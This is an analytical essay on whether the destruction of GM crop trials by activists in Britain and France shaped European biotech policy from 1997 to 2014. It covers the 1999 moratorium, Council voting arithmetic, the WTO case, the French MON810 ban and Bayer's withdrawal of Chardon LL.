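The supermarkets' decisions followed the timing of these events more closely than the timing of the attacks. Iceland, a frozen-food chain, announced in March 1998 that it would remove GM ingredients from its own-brand products, before most of the damage to GM crops in Britain. Its larger rivals did not follow during the summer of 1998, when activists were wrecking trials. Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's announced withdrawals in March 1999, a few weeks after the revival of the Pusztai affair, and Tesco, Nestlé UK and Unilever's British business had joined them by the end of April.

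A year of ruined plots may have made editors more willing to run a story about rats and potatoes, and retailers more nervous when they read it. The dates are consistent with this. But retailers sold food made mostly from imported soya and maize, none of which came from the trial plots, and they had to fear their customers' reaction to the ingredients.

### The declarations of June 1999

Two more scares came just before the environment ministers met in Luxembourg on 24 June 1999. In late May, Belgian authorities admitted that dioxins, a group of toxic chemicals, had got into animal feed, and shops cleared chicken and eggs from their shelves. The same month, American researchers reported that pollen from Bt maize had killed caterpillars of the monarch butterfly in a laboratory. Kuntz notes that later work found the risk to be negligible for most types of Bt maize, though higher for Bt-176.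 According to The Independent, the Commission put new applications on hold because of the butterfly study. The study is the only event that an EU body is on record as citing for a pause at that time, and it had no connection with protest.

The ministers' meeting lasted 20 hours and ended at half past five in the morning. France asked for a formal moratorium, and Britain replied that it would be illegal (Castle 1999, *EU agrees on tougher GM food control*). The ministers did not adopt one and instead issued two separate declarations. The Danish parliamentary document *Erklæringer om grundbetingelser for GMO-håndtering* (eu.dk 1999) reproduces both.

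Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg signed the first statement, saying they would take steps to have new authorisations suspended until the EU adopted rules on labelling and traceability, meaning the ability to follow a GM product through the food chain. Austria, Belgium, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden signed the second, milder statement, which promised a "thoroughly precautionary approach" and said they would authorise no product until it was shown to be harmless. Britain, Ireland and Portugal signed neither. The Irish Times' *EU to bring in moratorium on the approval of new GM foods* reported that the German minister, Jürgen Trittin, called the result a de facto moratorium but added that "legally speaking, we can't call it that".

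A Commission spokesman told Castle that finding a qualified majority had been impossible for the past year. The declarations therefore made public a deadlock that had begun around mid-1998.

### How the votes added up

In 1999 the fifteen members of the Council shared 87 votes, with larger states holding more. A qualified majority needed 62, so 26 votes could block it. Abstaining had the same effect as voting against, since only votes in favour counted. France and Italy had 10 votes each, Greece 5, Denmark 3 and Luxembourg 2, a total of 30, which was enough to block a qualified majority.

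| States withholding their votes | Votes withheld | Most votes possible in favour (62 needed) | Approval blocked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 30 | 57 | Yes |
| The five without Luxembourg | 28 | 59 | Yes |
| The five without Denmark | 27 | 60 | Yes |
| The five without Greece | 25 | 62 | No |
| The five without Italy | 20 | 67 | No |
| The five without France | 20 | 67 | No |
| The five without France, plus Austria and Belgium | 29 | 58 | Yes |

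The five governments could block an approval only if France, Italy and Greece all took part, so pressure on any of those three could in principle have decided the matter. Of the three, activists had repeatedly attacked trials only in France. They had damaged far more sites in Britain, yet the British government, which had 10 votes, used its influence against the moratorium. If destroying trials had been enough to change a government's position, Britain should have been among the first to sign.

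The block also depended less on France than the five states' combined votes suggest. If France had stayed in favour of approvals, as it was in 1996, the other four would have had 20 votes. Austria, which had already banned Bt-176, would have brought them to 24, and any other signatory of the second declaration would have taken them past the 26 needed to block approvals, since even Finland, the smallest of these states, had three votes. Kuntz counts Austria and Belgium among the states that backed the block. This alliance would have been looser, because the second declaration's signatories had promised caution rather than suspension, and it would have lacked the large state that was pressing hardest for a formal halt. Even so, French support for approvals would not necessarily have reopened the market.

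### Why the Commission did not approve crops anyway

According to Castle, 11 applications from seven member states were waiting in June 1999. The Commission could have approved crops on its own when the Council failed to act, as it had done with Bt-176. Arguably it had to, because the 1990 directive followed one of the procedures in the general 1987 decision on committee procedures under which the measures "shall be adopted by the Commission". In its WTO defence, the European Communities said only that the Commission "can" adopt them. A company with a stalled application could have asked the European Court of Justice to rule on the failure to act, but according to that defence, none had done so for the products in dispute.

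So the Commission could lawfully have approved crops during the moratorium but chose not to. It was in a weak position to try. All the commissioners had resigned in March 1999 over allegations of fraud and mismanagement, and they stayed on only as caretakers until September. The last time the Commission had overridden objections, over Bt-176, three states had responded with bans, which the Council declined to lift. The Commission also risked defeat in the Council, which, by the European Communities' account, could reject a proposal by qualified majority. The twelve states that had signed one declaration or the other had 69 votes. edie's *EU*, a report by an environmental news service, quotes Trittin as saying that all delegations opposed new authorisations under the existing rules.

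According to CORDIS's *Commissioner calls for explanation of GMO hypocrisy*, the Commission did not favour a general suspension and put its effort into the new directive. It was also reluctant to challenge the national bans. In December 1999, as public suspicion of GM food grew, its senior environment official told Mann (1999), a Reuters reporter, that legal action against the states that had imposed them was unlikely soon.

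Protest could therefore have affected the moratorium by swaying one of the three governments that the blocking minority depended on, or by making the Commission afraid to overrule them. For the Commission, the mood across Europe mattered more than the number of trials destroyed in any one country.

Events in 2004 confirm that the Commission's choice was decisive. On 8 December 2003, with the new laws in place, a committee of member states voted on importing a GM maize from the Swiss company Syngenta. Scott, in *No lifting of Euro GM ban, yet*, reports that it split six to six with three abstentions. Britain, Finland, Ireland, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden voted in favour, but together they had 33 votes, barely half of what they needed. Approvals still resumed within months, because the Commission began to grant them itself when the states could not agree. Tiberghien and Papic count nine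 approvals by May 2006.

### The laws of 2001 and 2003

Directive 2001/18/EC took almost three years to pass. The Commission published its proposal in May 1998, the ministers reached political agreement at the meeting of June 1999 (France, Ireland and Italy abstained), and the Council and Parliament adopted the text on 12 March 2001. Member states had until 17 October 2002 to put it into national law. It made four main changes:

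- **Risk assessment.** An annex set out common principles, so that authorities in different countries would ask the same questions, including about indirect and delayed effects.
- **Monitoring.** Companies had to submit a plan for watching a crop's effects after it went on sale.
- **Time limits.** An approval would last at most ten years, after which the company had to apply again.
- **Labelling and traceability.** Products containing GM organisms had to say so, and companies had to be able to trace them.

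Pending applications had to meet the new requirements. Companies had until 17 January 2003 to complete their dossiers, and the EU treated applications still incomplete after that date as withdrawn. The moratorium therefore led to extra work for applicants as well as a delay.

Attacks from the summer of 1998 onwards came early enough to affect what ministers and members of Parliament added to the proposal, but too late to affect the decision to make it. In 1999, for example, the ministers agreed to let authorities weigh ethical questions. They rejected compulsory liability for damage and refused to include social and economic effects in the assessment. The Confédération paysanne got almost nothing from the directive on patents or corporate power.

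The new directive did not end the moratorium. BioWorld, a biotechnology news service, reported from a ministers' meeting in Paris that the five states still insisted on further rules on labelling, traceability and liability. The EU met most of that demand in September 2003. Regulation 1829/2003 set up a single procedure for GM food and animal feed. It also abolished a shortcut under the novel-foods law that let a company sell food made from a GM crop if a national authority found it "substantially equivalent" to ordinary food. All thirteen GM foods that had come to market under that law had used the shortcut. Regulation 1830/2003 required each business in the supply chain to pass on information about GM content. Together, the two regulations made labels compulsory for food made from GM crops even when no modified DNA remained, as in refined oil.

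The five governments had asked for these two regulations in 1999, so anything that helped bring about the moratorium deserves some credit for them too. But the regulations concern information for shoppers, retailers and food companies, so they address the 1996 complaints about unlabelled soya much more directly than complaints about trials.

### The WTO case

The United States began proceedings at the WTO in May 2003, and Canada and Argentina brought parallel cases. According to the panel's report, the WTO's *European Communities* (2006), the three countries challenged the general moratorium, the delays to particular products and the national bans. The European Communities replied that no moratorium existed, formal or informal, and that each application had taken as long as its risks required.

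The panel did not accept this. In its final report of 29 September 2006, it found that a general moratorium had been in force when the case began and had led to undue delay. According to the summary in InforMEA's *European Communities — Measures Affecting the Approval and Marketing of Biotech Products* (2006), the panel attributed the failure to approve crops to the five states, the Commission, or both. It also found that none of the national bans rested on a proper risk assessment, although there was enough evidence for one.

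The ruling undermines the official explanation of the bans. If the governments had no adequate scientific case, they had another reason for imposing them. Howse and Horn, in *European Communities*, a legal and economic analysis of the ruling, think a lack of public confidence was certainly one reason, though they also see some genuine second thoughts about the science.

The European Communities' submission lists twelve contested bans, counting each crop in each country separately. Italy had imposed four, Austria three, France two, and Germany, Greece and Luxembourg one each. Britain had imposed none. Countries without a campaign of crop destruction imposed most of the bans, so the bans did not follow the pattern of attacks.

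### The reasons that officials gave

None of these documents gives crop destruction as a reason for tightening a rule. Both declarations of June 1999 refer to restoring public and market trust. The European Communities' explanation for replacing the 1990 directive cites new scientific understanding, differences between national authorities, and international negotiations on the Cartagena Protocol, a treaty on trade in living GM organisms.

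When EU officials did mention the destruction of trials, they treated it as a problem for research. After the attack on the Alost trial in Belgium, the research commissioner, Philippe Busquin, warned that such attacks could leave Europe less able to assess risks. CORDIS's *Attacks on GMO trials could hold Europe back, says Busquin* does not report him suggesting that the law was too lax. Officials changed only one rule because of the attacks, the rule on publishing trial locations, and the change gave trials more protection.

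The silence of official papers about direct action is weak evidence that it had no effect, since governments do not like to admit that lawbreakers influenced them. In the WTO case the European Communities had a particular reason to avoid the subject, because their defence depended on showing that the delays were about risk. References to "public confidence" could also describe a mood that the activists had helped to create, but they could equally describe the public's reaction to BSE, dioxins and unlabelled soya.

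The WTO defence also shows how destroying trials could have worked against strict regulation. The European Communities cited the British farm-scale trials as its example of proven environmental harm. Those trials found that growing herbicide-tolerant crops with their matching weedkillers could reduce wildlife in the fields. If activists had destroyed enough of the trials to spoil the results, the European Communities would have lacked its best evidence in the case.

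### How scholars explain the European turn

Scholars have proposed at least seven explanations for the change in European policy, and crop destruction is not the main cause in any of them. The scholars disagree on how much campaigners mattered.

David Vogel's *The Politics of Precaution* (2012) gives the most weight to failures of government. Vogel compares European and American rules on many risks, including food, chemicals and air pollution, and finds that from about 1990 Europe became stricter on most of them. After BSE and similar failures, voters no longer trusted regulators, and politicians responded with tighter rules. A campaign against one technology can't explain a shift across so many subjects. Vogel's account explains differences within Europe less well, since Britain had the worst BSE outbreak but its government argued against the moratorium.

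Institutions can account for some of those differences. In *When Cooperation Fails* (2009), Mark Pollack and Gregory Shaffer emphasise that the EU decided early to regulate GM organisms as a separate class, and that both approving a crop and changing the law required large majorities. Once a few governments opposed new approvals, they could block both, whatever their reasons. This explains why the moratorium lasted more fully than it explains why it began. The five states had only four votes more than they needed to block approvals, so influencing a single government could have been enough to close the European market to new crops.

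Tiberghien and Papic start from the same deadlock but stress the people who exploited it. They argue that small states such as Austria, networks of regions and coalitions of campaign groups gained influence because the EU's central institutions were divided and lacked legitimacy. Their main evidence is the record of Council votes after 2003, when Austria and its allies repeatedly denied the Commission a majority. In June 2005 the Council went further and voted down eight proposals to lift national bans, its first qualified majority against the Commission on GM crops, according to Times Higher Education's *GMOs* (2005). In their account, lobbying, referendums and ministers' tactics drove policy. This fits early 1997 well, since Austria and Luxembourg acted before there was a sizeable protest movement in the fields.

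Bernauer, a political scientist who later led the study of what protection cost in Switzerland, explains Europe's rules through a combination of public opinion, interest groups and federal politics. European consumers were more hostile than American ones and trusted their regulators less, so campaign groups found it easier to mobilise them. The campaigns then split the industry, because supermarkets and food manufacturers had brands to protect and little to gain from GM ingredients. When a strict government banned a crop, as Austria did, the EU had to choose between a fragmented market and stricter rules for everyone. It repeatedly chose stricter rules, a process Bernauer calls "ratcheting up". He does not list crop destruction among his causes, though it could count as a form of campaigning.

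Two other accounts give campaigners the main role. Rachel Schurman and William Munro, who interviewed activists and company managers for *Fighting for the Future of Food* (2010), argue that the industry's weak point was its supply chain. Seed companies sell to farmers, who don't much care what shoppers think, but the harvest has to pass through a few supermarket chains that care a great deal. If one chain drops GM ingredients, its competitors have to decide whether to be the ones still selling them. Christopher Ansell, Rahsaan Maxwell and Daniela Sicurelli, in *Protesting Food* (2006), attribute the movement's strength to its network. Environmental, consumer and farming groups that disagreed on much else cooperated across borders and could press local councils, national ministers and Brussels at once.

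In both accounts, crop destruction is one tactic among many. It could have given newspapers pictures and retailers another reason to worry. But the supply-chain argument suggests that the movement would have had most of its power without it, since supermarkets respond to their customers whether or not anyone destroys crops. The order of events in Britain supports this, because the large chains acted after a row about food safety.

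Economists tend to look at who stood to lose from GM crops. Zilberman, Graff and colleagues (2015), in *The Political Economy of Biotechnology*, point out that insect-resistant crops replace insecticides. They also note that many of the large pesticide makers were European, while most GM seed companies were American. Worldwide sales of farm chemicals fell by about 10 percent around 2000 as farmers spent the money on GM seed instead. European governments therefore had less reason than the American government to defend the technology. Zilberman and colleagues also give weight to environmental groups and to consumers' distrust of regulators.

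Bernauer rejects the protectionist version of this argument, and the list of stalled applications gives him some support. Of the 15 applications for release that were in dispute at the WTO and still pending in 2004, European companies had made seven alone (five from Bayer, one from Syngenta and one from the Swedish firm Amylogene), and Danish companies had made an eighth with Monsanto. A moratorium designed to protect European industry would therefore have delayed European companies' own applications. Economic interests may still explain why European farmers and manufacturers did not form a strong lobby to defend GM crops.

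### What the dates leave for destruction to explain

The outcomes differ in how much destruction came before them, and so in how much of a role it can have had.

| Outcome | Period of decision | Destruction by then | Possible contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| French refusal of Bt-176; bans in Austria, Italy and Luxembourg | Early 1997 | None in France, no campaign in Britain | None |
| Proposal for a stricter directive | Up to May 1998 | A few attacks | Very small |
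| British supermarket withdrawals | March 1998 to April 1999 | About 40 British sites by the end of 1998 | Some, probably less than the Pusztai affair |
| End of approvals and declarations | Mid-1998 to June 1999 | The same, and the start of the 1999 season | Real but uncertain, mainly through France |
| Final text of Directive 2001/18/EC | June 1999 to March 2001 | More than 100 British sites by the end of 1999 | Indirect, through the general mood |
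| Regulations of 2003 | 2001 to September 2003 | Repeated attacks in France and Britain | Indirect, as the price of ending the moratorium |

The moratorium is the only large outcome in which, judging by the dates, crop destruction could have played a substantial role, most directly by influencing the French government. In November 1997 the government authorised the growing of GM maize, and its Green environment minister, Dominique Voynet, said that maize posed no risk. On 25 May 1999 Voynet called for a halt to new approvals and a review of all the old ones, and by 23 June the whole government supported a European moratorium. The same coalition, with the same environment minister, had changed its position in nineteen months. During that time French activists continued to destroy crops, but a court also ruled against Bt-176, a citizens' conference asked for clearer regulation, and news of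 the butterfly experiment reached France.

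## France and Britain: case histories of the two largest campaigns

Activists destroyed more GM crops in France and Britain than anywhere else in Europe, so any effect on policy should be easiest to find there. In France, the destruction could have influenced the government's decision to support a moratorium in June 1999 or its ban on MON810 in 2008. In Britain, the decisive events came in March 2004, when ministers approved a GM maize in principle and its owner, the German company Bayer, abandoned it three weeks later.

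Doherty and Hayes judged both campaigns successful "by any yardstick". For Britain, they drew on 58 biographical interviews from 2000 to 2002 and on newsletters and online archives. For France, they held eleven interviews and attended meetings and trials. The people they quote are nearly all campaigners, so the article is good evidence of what activists did and believed, but weaker evidence of why a minister or a company gave way. They set out to explain why the French mostly acted openly and the British at night, and they mention the campaigns' success only in passing.

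They argue that each movement followed habits it already had. French activists presented themselves as responsible citizens of the Republic, and appealed to de Gaulle's disobedience and to a right of insurrection in the constitution of 1793. The British groups had grown out of peace camps and road protests that put individual conscience ahead of group discipline. They distrusted the courts, refused to appoint spokespeople and liked to use humour, as in a press release about a ruined field in Fife that purported to come from aliens.

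French farmers grew GM maize in 1998 and again from 2005 to 2007, whereas British farmers never grew any GM crop commercially. This suggests that destruction did not work mainly through publicity. If it had, the French method should have had more effect, because it gave reporters named defendants to write about and ministers a national organisation to negotiate with. The comparison is rough because the French maize protected against the corn borer, which was not a serious pest in Britain.

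Doherty and Hayes also note that both countries had centralised governments and that centre-left cabinets took office in both in 1997. These cabinets supported GM crops overall, but their environment ministers, Dominique Voynet and Michael Meacher, sympathised with the opponents. Doherty and Hayes use such similarities to explain why activists in both countries turned to direct action. The similarities could equally explain why both governments made concessions, whether or not direct action influenced them.

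### French ministers and the attacks, 1998 to 2005

The French campaign became famous slightly too late to explain why the government began supporting a moratorium in June 1999. Doherty and Hayes call the actions before 2003 "somewhat sporadic and localized". Attacks on public research began only that June, when activists destroyed rapeseed at INRA and rice in a glasshouse at CIRAD, a public institute for tropical agriculture. The campaign's leading figure was José Bové, a sheep farmer from the Confédération paysanne. According to Kuntz, he won the backing of much of the French left after 12 August 1999, when he and others wrecked a McDonald's in the southern town of Millau. The government had come out in favour of a moratorium seven weeks earlier.

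On 26 May, around the time of the decision, the agriculture minister, Jean Glavany, told Parliament that the moratorium on rapeseed and beet could extend to maize if new evidence of risk justified it, and he asked a monitoring committee to examine the butterfly study. Voynet later gave a different reason. Kuntz quotes her as saying, around the time of a parliamentary inquiry in 2000, that GM crops were mainly a problem for farmers' independence from large food companies, not for health or the environment. The Confédération paysanne had made that argument from the start, so it had reached at least one cabinet member. She may have picked it up from the publicity around ruined fields, ordinary lobbying or her own party.

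Kuntz thinks that accidents in the seed trade did lasting damage to the crops' reputation. In May 2000 it emerged that French farmers had unknowingly sown 600 hectares with rapeseed containing some GM seed. Glavany first said the plants did not need to be destroyed, but six days later the government decided to destroy them. In August it ordered the destruction of 46 hectares of soya with GM traces. In Kuntz's view, these episodes fixed the idea that a foreign gene is a form of pollution, and the activists in the fields did nothing to cause them.

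Ministers responded most visibly to the attacks in August 2001. The Confédération paysanne had demanded that the authorities destroy GM trials, and activists then destroyed several themselves. The research minister denounced their "obscurantism". Yves Cochet, the new Green environment minister, condemned the illegal acts but asked for a debate on growing GM crops outdoors. Glavany wanted extra precautions in trials. Prime Minister Lionel Jospin insisted that the attacks were illegal but also wanted better rules for trials. A public debate on GM crops and field trials followed in February 2002. The attacks, the ministers' replies and the debate were close enough in time to make a causal link likely.

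The activists gained little from it. Authorities kept approving trials. In 2005 a parliamentary mission recommended allowing no new ones that year, which Kuntz calls an attempt to placate the opponents. Trials were still in the ground that summer, however, and activists destroyed about half of them.

Punishment did not stop the campaign. French courts convicted many activists and imposed substantial fines and suspended prison sentences, especially on repeat offenders. Bové served 44 days in 2002 for the McDonald's attack and 42 days in 2003 for destroying rice at CIRAD, before a pardon from President Jacques Chirac. The Faucheurs volontaires started their national campaign, also in 2003, and shared the cost of fines. A former campaign director of the Confédération paysanne told Doherty and Hayes that fighting prosecutions together had obliged the member organisations to agree on a common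 case.

### MON810 and the bargain of 2007

French farmers resumed growing GM maize in 2005, with 493 hectares of MON810. By Kuntz's figures, they sowed 5,000 hectares in 2006 and 21,200 in 2007, even though activists attacked some of the fields and grain stores and nobody in France wanted to buy the grain, which went to livestock farmers in Spain. Destruction may have put off individual farmers, but it did not stop the crop from spreading. The area would probably have kept growing if the French government had not intervened.

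Kuntz describes that decision as a bargain. Nicolas Sarkozy, the candidate of the right, was the only candidate in the 2007 presidential election who had not come out against GM crops. Once elected, he wanted environmental groups to take part in the Grenelle de l'environnement, a national consultation planned for the autumn. His ministers negotiated with the groups over the summer and, according to Kuntz, assured them that the government would ban GM growing once the consultation was over. Monsanto was not invited. Doherty and Hayes refer to a "post-Grenelle commitment", so the two accounts may differ on when the government made the promise, but both date it before the end of 2007.

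Sixteen activists, including Bové, went on hunger strike in early January 2008 to demand something that ministers had already promised. On 11 January, after nine days, the government reluctantly agreed to suspend MON810. The strike may have prevented the government from breaking its promise, or from delaying until farmers had sown another crop that spring. A season's delay would have mattered because the planted area was growing fast, but the strike cannot explain why ministers made the promise in the first place.

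Sarkozy gave up little by making the promise, and in return he got a consultation that environmentalists would applaud. Every other presidential candidate had come out against GM crops, surveys had shown public hostility to them for years, and only a small minority of maize growers stood to lose anything.

The destruction of crops may still have influenced what the bargain was about. Doherty and Hayes credit the Faucheurs volontaires with putting GM crops at the top of the agricultural and environmental agenda. They also report that Nathalie Kosciusko-Morizet, then a junior environment minister, formally received leaders of the movement at the end of July 2007, during the summer when Kuntz says the negotiations took place. This is some of the best evidence of influence in the French case, since people who had organised the destruction of crops met a minister just before she and her colleagues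 conceded a ban. But Greenpeace and the other groups would surely have asked for the ban anyway. Destruction probably helped to make GM maize one of the main conditions for the groups' cooperation, but it is hard to credit it with more.

### The ban in court

The French government then spent six years defending the ban. Kuntz gives the sequence:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| February 2008 | France invokes the safeguard clause; the European Food Safety Authority rejects its scientific case |
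| September 2011 | The European Court of Justice finds the ban illegal |
| November 2011 | The Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, does the same |
| February 2012 | The government justifies a new ban as an emergency measure; the food safety authority rejects that case too |
| August 2013 | The Conseil d'État annuls the second ban |
| March 2014 | A ministerial order bans GM maize just before sowing |
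| May 2014 | Parliament adopts a law with the same effect |

The European court objected in 2011 on procedural grounds, because France had used the safeguard clause where EU law required an emergency measure, which needs evidence of a serious risk. Kuntz also objects to the science. He argues that the chairman of the committee that reviewed MON810 in January 2008 made false claims about a draft by the committee's own scientists.

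Governments of the right and the left both renewed the ban after losing in court. By then activists had almost nothing left to destroy, so continuing attacks cannot have kept the ban in place. More likely, no minister saw any advantage in allowing the maize again. Some ministers also agreed with the activists. Philippe Martin, the Socialist environment minister in 2013, had publicly supported the destruction of trials.

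### Secret sites and a new offence

The attacks also led to a legal dispute over how much the public could know about trials. A man had asked the mayor of Sausheim, in Alsace, for the records of GM trials in the commune and had not received all of them. In February 2009 the European Court of Justice went further than the Paris court had in 2001, ruling in his case that a government could not withhold a trial's location to protect public order, because the 2001 directive made that information public. Officials therefore could not use the risk of destruction as a legal ground for secrecy, and had to protect trials by guarding them or punishing the people who attacked them.

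The French Parliament made destroying an authorised GM crop a specific offence in a law of 25 June 2008. The maximum penalty was two years in prison and a fine of €75,000, or three years and €150,000 if the crop was a research trial. The law is the clearest sign of a backlash in either country, and it came only five months after the government had given in on MON810. Politicians were willing to give up a commercial crop that few people wanted, but most still disapproved of attacks on research.

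The activists had meanwhile moved closer to official politics. The Confédération paysanne worked on amendments to the 2008 bill. Its former campaign director thought it would hardly have done so two years earlier. In August 2008, two months after the law passed, about a hundred activists destroyed a trial of GM maize at Valdivienne in western France. Doherty and Hayes note that, for the first time, the government issued no statement condemning such an action.

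### The vines at Colmar

INRA's trial of GM vines at Colmar tested the idea that opponents will leave an experiment alone if they have helped to design it. Only the roots were modified, not the part of the vine that bears grapes. The change was meant to protect against fanleaf virus, which worms in the soil spread from plant to plant. An earlier trial in Champagne had ended in 1999 without being attacked. According to *"Interactive Technology Assessment" and Beyond*, INRA's partners pulled out after the satirical weekly *Le Canard enchaîné* ran an article about "GM bubbles in Champagne", because they did not want to defend such a wine to the public.

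INRA set up a local committee at Colmar in 2003. Its members included winegrowers, a consumer association, a nature society, a neighbour of the site and the Confédération paysanne, and most of them opposed GM crops. The committee changed the experiment considerably. It chose a grape variety that nobody grows in Alsace, so that visitors would not associate the trial with local wine. It also had the flowers removed from all 1,588 plants, although only 70 had GM roots. When a winegrower asked whether worms in the plot could pick up a gene and carry it away, the researcher in charge replied that the question made no scientific sense. The chairman overruled him, and INRA buried a membrane under the plot to keep the worms in.

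In September 2009 a man acting alone cut the tops off the vines. The attack attracted attention, accounting for more than 80 of the 282 press articles about the trial between 2003 and 2010. But much of the response was sympathetic to the researchers. The committee voted unanimously to start again, and politicians from several parties, including a Green senator, wrote in support, as did an organic farming association.

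The same happened after activists uprooted the replanted trial in August 2010. The ministers of research and agriculture visited the site and publicly promised to pay for a new start, but INRA still gave up. The project had local support and the committee had won over many opponents, but a few dozen people who had taken no part in the committee's work were enough to stop the trial.

A court first fined the activists, but on 14 May 2014 an appeal court acquitted 54 of them, ruling that the government had made "a manifest error of assessment" of the risk when it authorised the experiment. The official risk assessors had approved the experiment several times, and twelve heads of research institutions and universities protested against the judgment in a joint statement. The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, could still overturn the ruling, but it was a success for the strategy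 of open destruction, which aims to use activists' trials to challenge government policy. Future applicants also could not be sure that a criminal court would accept their permits as valid.

### Lyng and the British juries

Britain's best-known trial had a similar result but less effect on policy. On 26 July 1999, 28 Greenpeace volunteers, led by the organisation's director, Lord Melchett, cut down part of a GM maize crop at Lyng in Norfolk. In April 2000 a jury cleared them of theft but could not agree on criminal damage (Greenpeace, 2000). At a retrial that September, a second jury acquitted them of that charge too. The Independent's *Greenpeace GM crop attack declared legal* explains that the Criminal Damage Act of 1971 allows a person to damage property to protect other property, and that the jury accepted that the volunteers had been protecting neighbouring crops from GM pollen.

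Melchett called on the government and the companies to stop growing GM crops. The government replied that the trials would continue, and they did. In FWi's *GM acquittal sets no precedent* (2000), an agricultural lawyer pointed out that another jury could decide a similar case differently. Prosecutors said they would keep judging each case on its merits. But the verdict fit a pattern of leniency. Doherty and Hayes count only two cases in England and Wales that ended in convictions, both with small fines.

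Lyng received more public attention than any other British action, according to Doherty and Hayes, but it caused quarrels. Greenpeace had not consulted genetiX snowball, which had planned to act at the same site. Greenpeace branches in other countries thought the action compromised their commitment to non-violence.

### What the farm-scale evaluations found

The field at Lyng was part of the farm-scale evaluations, the government's large experiment on GM crops and wildlife. Margaret Beckett, then environment secretary, told Parliament that the government agreed to test whether herbicide-tolerant crops harmed wildlife after English Nature, its conservation adviser, warned in 1998 that they might (Hansard, 2004). *GM Crops in the UK* (2004), a UK Parliament briefing for members, reports that the government also had a voluntary agreement with the industry that nobody would grow GM crops commercially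 until the trials were over. This was in effect a British moratorium, and unlike the European one, it also covered crops that the EU had already approved.

Crop destruction may have made ministers more willing to agree to the trials. Covert attacks multiplied in 1998, and Doherty and Hayes describe Prime Minister Tony Blair's move from wholehearted support for GM crops to a policy of testing them. But English Nature had an ecological argument and an official right to be heard, and it is the only body Beckett credited.

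The researchers split each field in two. The farmer grew a GM crop with its matching weedkiller on one half and a conventional crop, managed in the usual way, on the other. The researchers then counted weeds, seeds and insects on both halves. They calculated that they needed 60 to 75 fields of each crop to detect an effect despite differences in weather and soil. The organisers planned some spare sites, partly because "people are going around trashing sites", as a government spokesperson says in edie's *GM committee publishes rules for next year's UK trials*.

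The precaution worked, and even if activists hit a fifth of the sites, as they claimed, they did not spoil the experiment. Squire, one of the scientists in charge, writes in *Some personal remarks on the Farm Scale Evaluations of GMHT crops* that damage had very little effect on the results "in terms of data lost". By the end, many of his colleagues thought of the damage much as they thought of bad weather. *Ecological plasticity governs ecosystem services in multilayer networks*, a later study that reused data from 187 of the fields, cites analyses showing that the experiment had more than enough statistical power.

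The main results came out in October 2003. Walgate's *Mixed results in GM crop trial* reported that GM rapeseed and beet were worse for wildlife than conventional varieties, and GM maize was better. The timing and strength of the weedkillers caused these differences, not the inserted genes. Farmers spray conventional beet and rapeseed mostly around sowing, so weeds that come up later survive and set seed. They could spray the GM crops later in the season, which killed those weeds too and left fewer insects and less seed for birds. GM beet had one sixth the mass of weeds found in conventional beet, and GM rapeseed had about one third of the conventional level, according to Third World Network's *GM Oilseed and Beet Damaging to Biodiversity* (2003).

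The result for maize was different because most farmers sprayed the conventional crop with atrazine, a very effective weedkiller that the EU was about to withdraw. Parliament's Environmental Audit Committee therefore called the comparison invalid and wanted no commercial planting until there had been new trials, according to BioCentury's *U.K. releases anti-GMO report* (2004). Perry, Firbank and Champion, in *Ban on triazine herbicides likely to reduce but not negate relative benefits*, tested this objection using the conventional fields, about a quarter of the total, where farmers had used other weedkillers. They found that atrazine had biased the comparison, but not enough to reverse the result. GM maize still had about 1.5 times as much wildlife, an advantage about a third smaller than first stated, The Independent reported.

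On 9 March 2004 Beckett announced that Britain would oppose growing these types of GM beet and rapeseed anywhere in the EU if farmers managed them as in the trials. Britain had argued against the 1999 moratorium, and the evidence that changed its position came from these trials, which activists had tried to destroy.

### Why Bayer gave up Chardon LL

Beckett accepted the maize, a Bayer variety called Chardon LL, on two conditions. The EU had to amend its approval to require farmers to grow it as in the trials or in some equally harmless way. Bayer also had to monitor changes in weedkiller use on conventional maize and supply new evidence if it wanted to renew the approval. The variety still needed a place on the national seed list and clearance for its weedkiller. The government had yet to decide how far GM fields should be from other fields, and it wanted the GM industry to fund any compensation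 for neighbours whose crops lost value. Beckett expected no planting before spring 2005, and the EU approval ran out in October 2006, which left Bayer at most two harvests before it had to apply again.

On 31 March Bayer dropped its bid to grow GM crops in Britain. Bayer CropScience (2004) said that the government had still not specified the conditions, and that another "open-ended" delay would make the five-year-old variety "economically non-viable". The environment ministry called this a commercial decision, according to Clennell (2004), in *GM giant abandons bid to grow crops in Britain*.

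The trial results cannot have been the reason, since maize was the one crop that had done well in them. The conditions clearly mattered, but Bayer had a motive to stress them because it was pressing for lighter regulation. It complained that new rules should help companies get GM crops grown in Britain, not keep the crops out.

Other remarks by the company suggest that the maize had become a poor product. A Bayer spokesman admitted that British demand for feed maize was "very limited" in any case, according to eFeedLink (2004), a trade news service. Mason (2004), in the Financial Times, wrote that Chardon LL had lost its advantage over rival varieties while the controversy delayed it. eFeedLink also reported that nobody in the EU was growing it commercially, five years after its approval in the Netherlands. Clennell says that Dutch farmers did grow it, but the parliamentary briefing of January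 2004 names Spain as the only EU country growing GM crops, which supports eFeedLink's account. If eFeedLink is right, Chardon LL had also failed in countries without a campaign of destruction.

Doherty and Hayes point to more than 50 protests against Bayer in the months before it withdrew, a figure from an activist newsletter. They say only that the withdrawal followed the protests. Bayer did not mention the protests, though a company might well keep quiet about such a reason. They may have given Bayer another reason to leave, but a small market, an ageing variety and two uncertain seasons are enough to explain the decision.

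Protest is more likely to have influenced the outcome earlier, by helping to cause the delay. Chardon LL might have sold in 1999, but it was delayed for the next five years, mostly because of the farm-scale evaluations and the industry's promise not to plant before they ended. Crop destruction contributed to Bayer's withdrawal only to the extent that it helped bring about those trials.

No other company was ready to take Bayer's place. In September 2004 the government told Parliament that it did not expect commercial GM crops before 2008 (Hansard, 2004). British research centres tried to restart trials in 2007 and 2008, but activists destroyed or disrupted those too.

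### Farmers, researchers and threats

Some of the people who suffered most from the attacks had little influence on policy. William Brigham, the farmer at Lyng, said the raid had frightened his family and accused Greenpeace of using "bully boy tactics" against a small farm. Squire writes that none of the scientists in the farm-scale evaluations suffered physical attacks or damage to their own property, as far as he knows, but that some of the farmers did. Insults at public meetings and in the media put great stress on a few senior researchers. In a 2005 press report, which the campaign site GMWatch reposted as *Extremists' protests halt GM crop trials*, an industry representative, Dr Little, called the loss of fields "the least of our problems" and said that people had intimidated staff and scrawled on their property.

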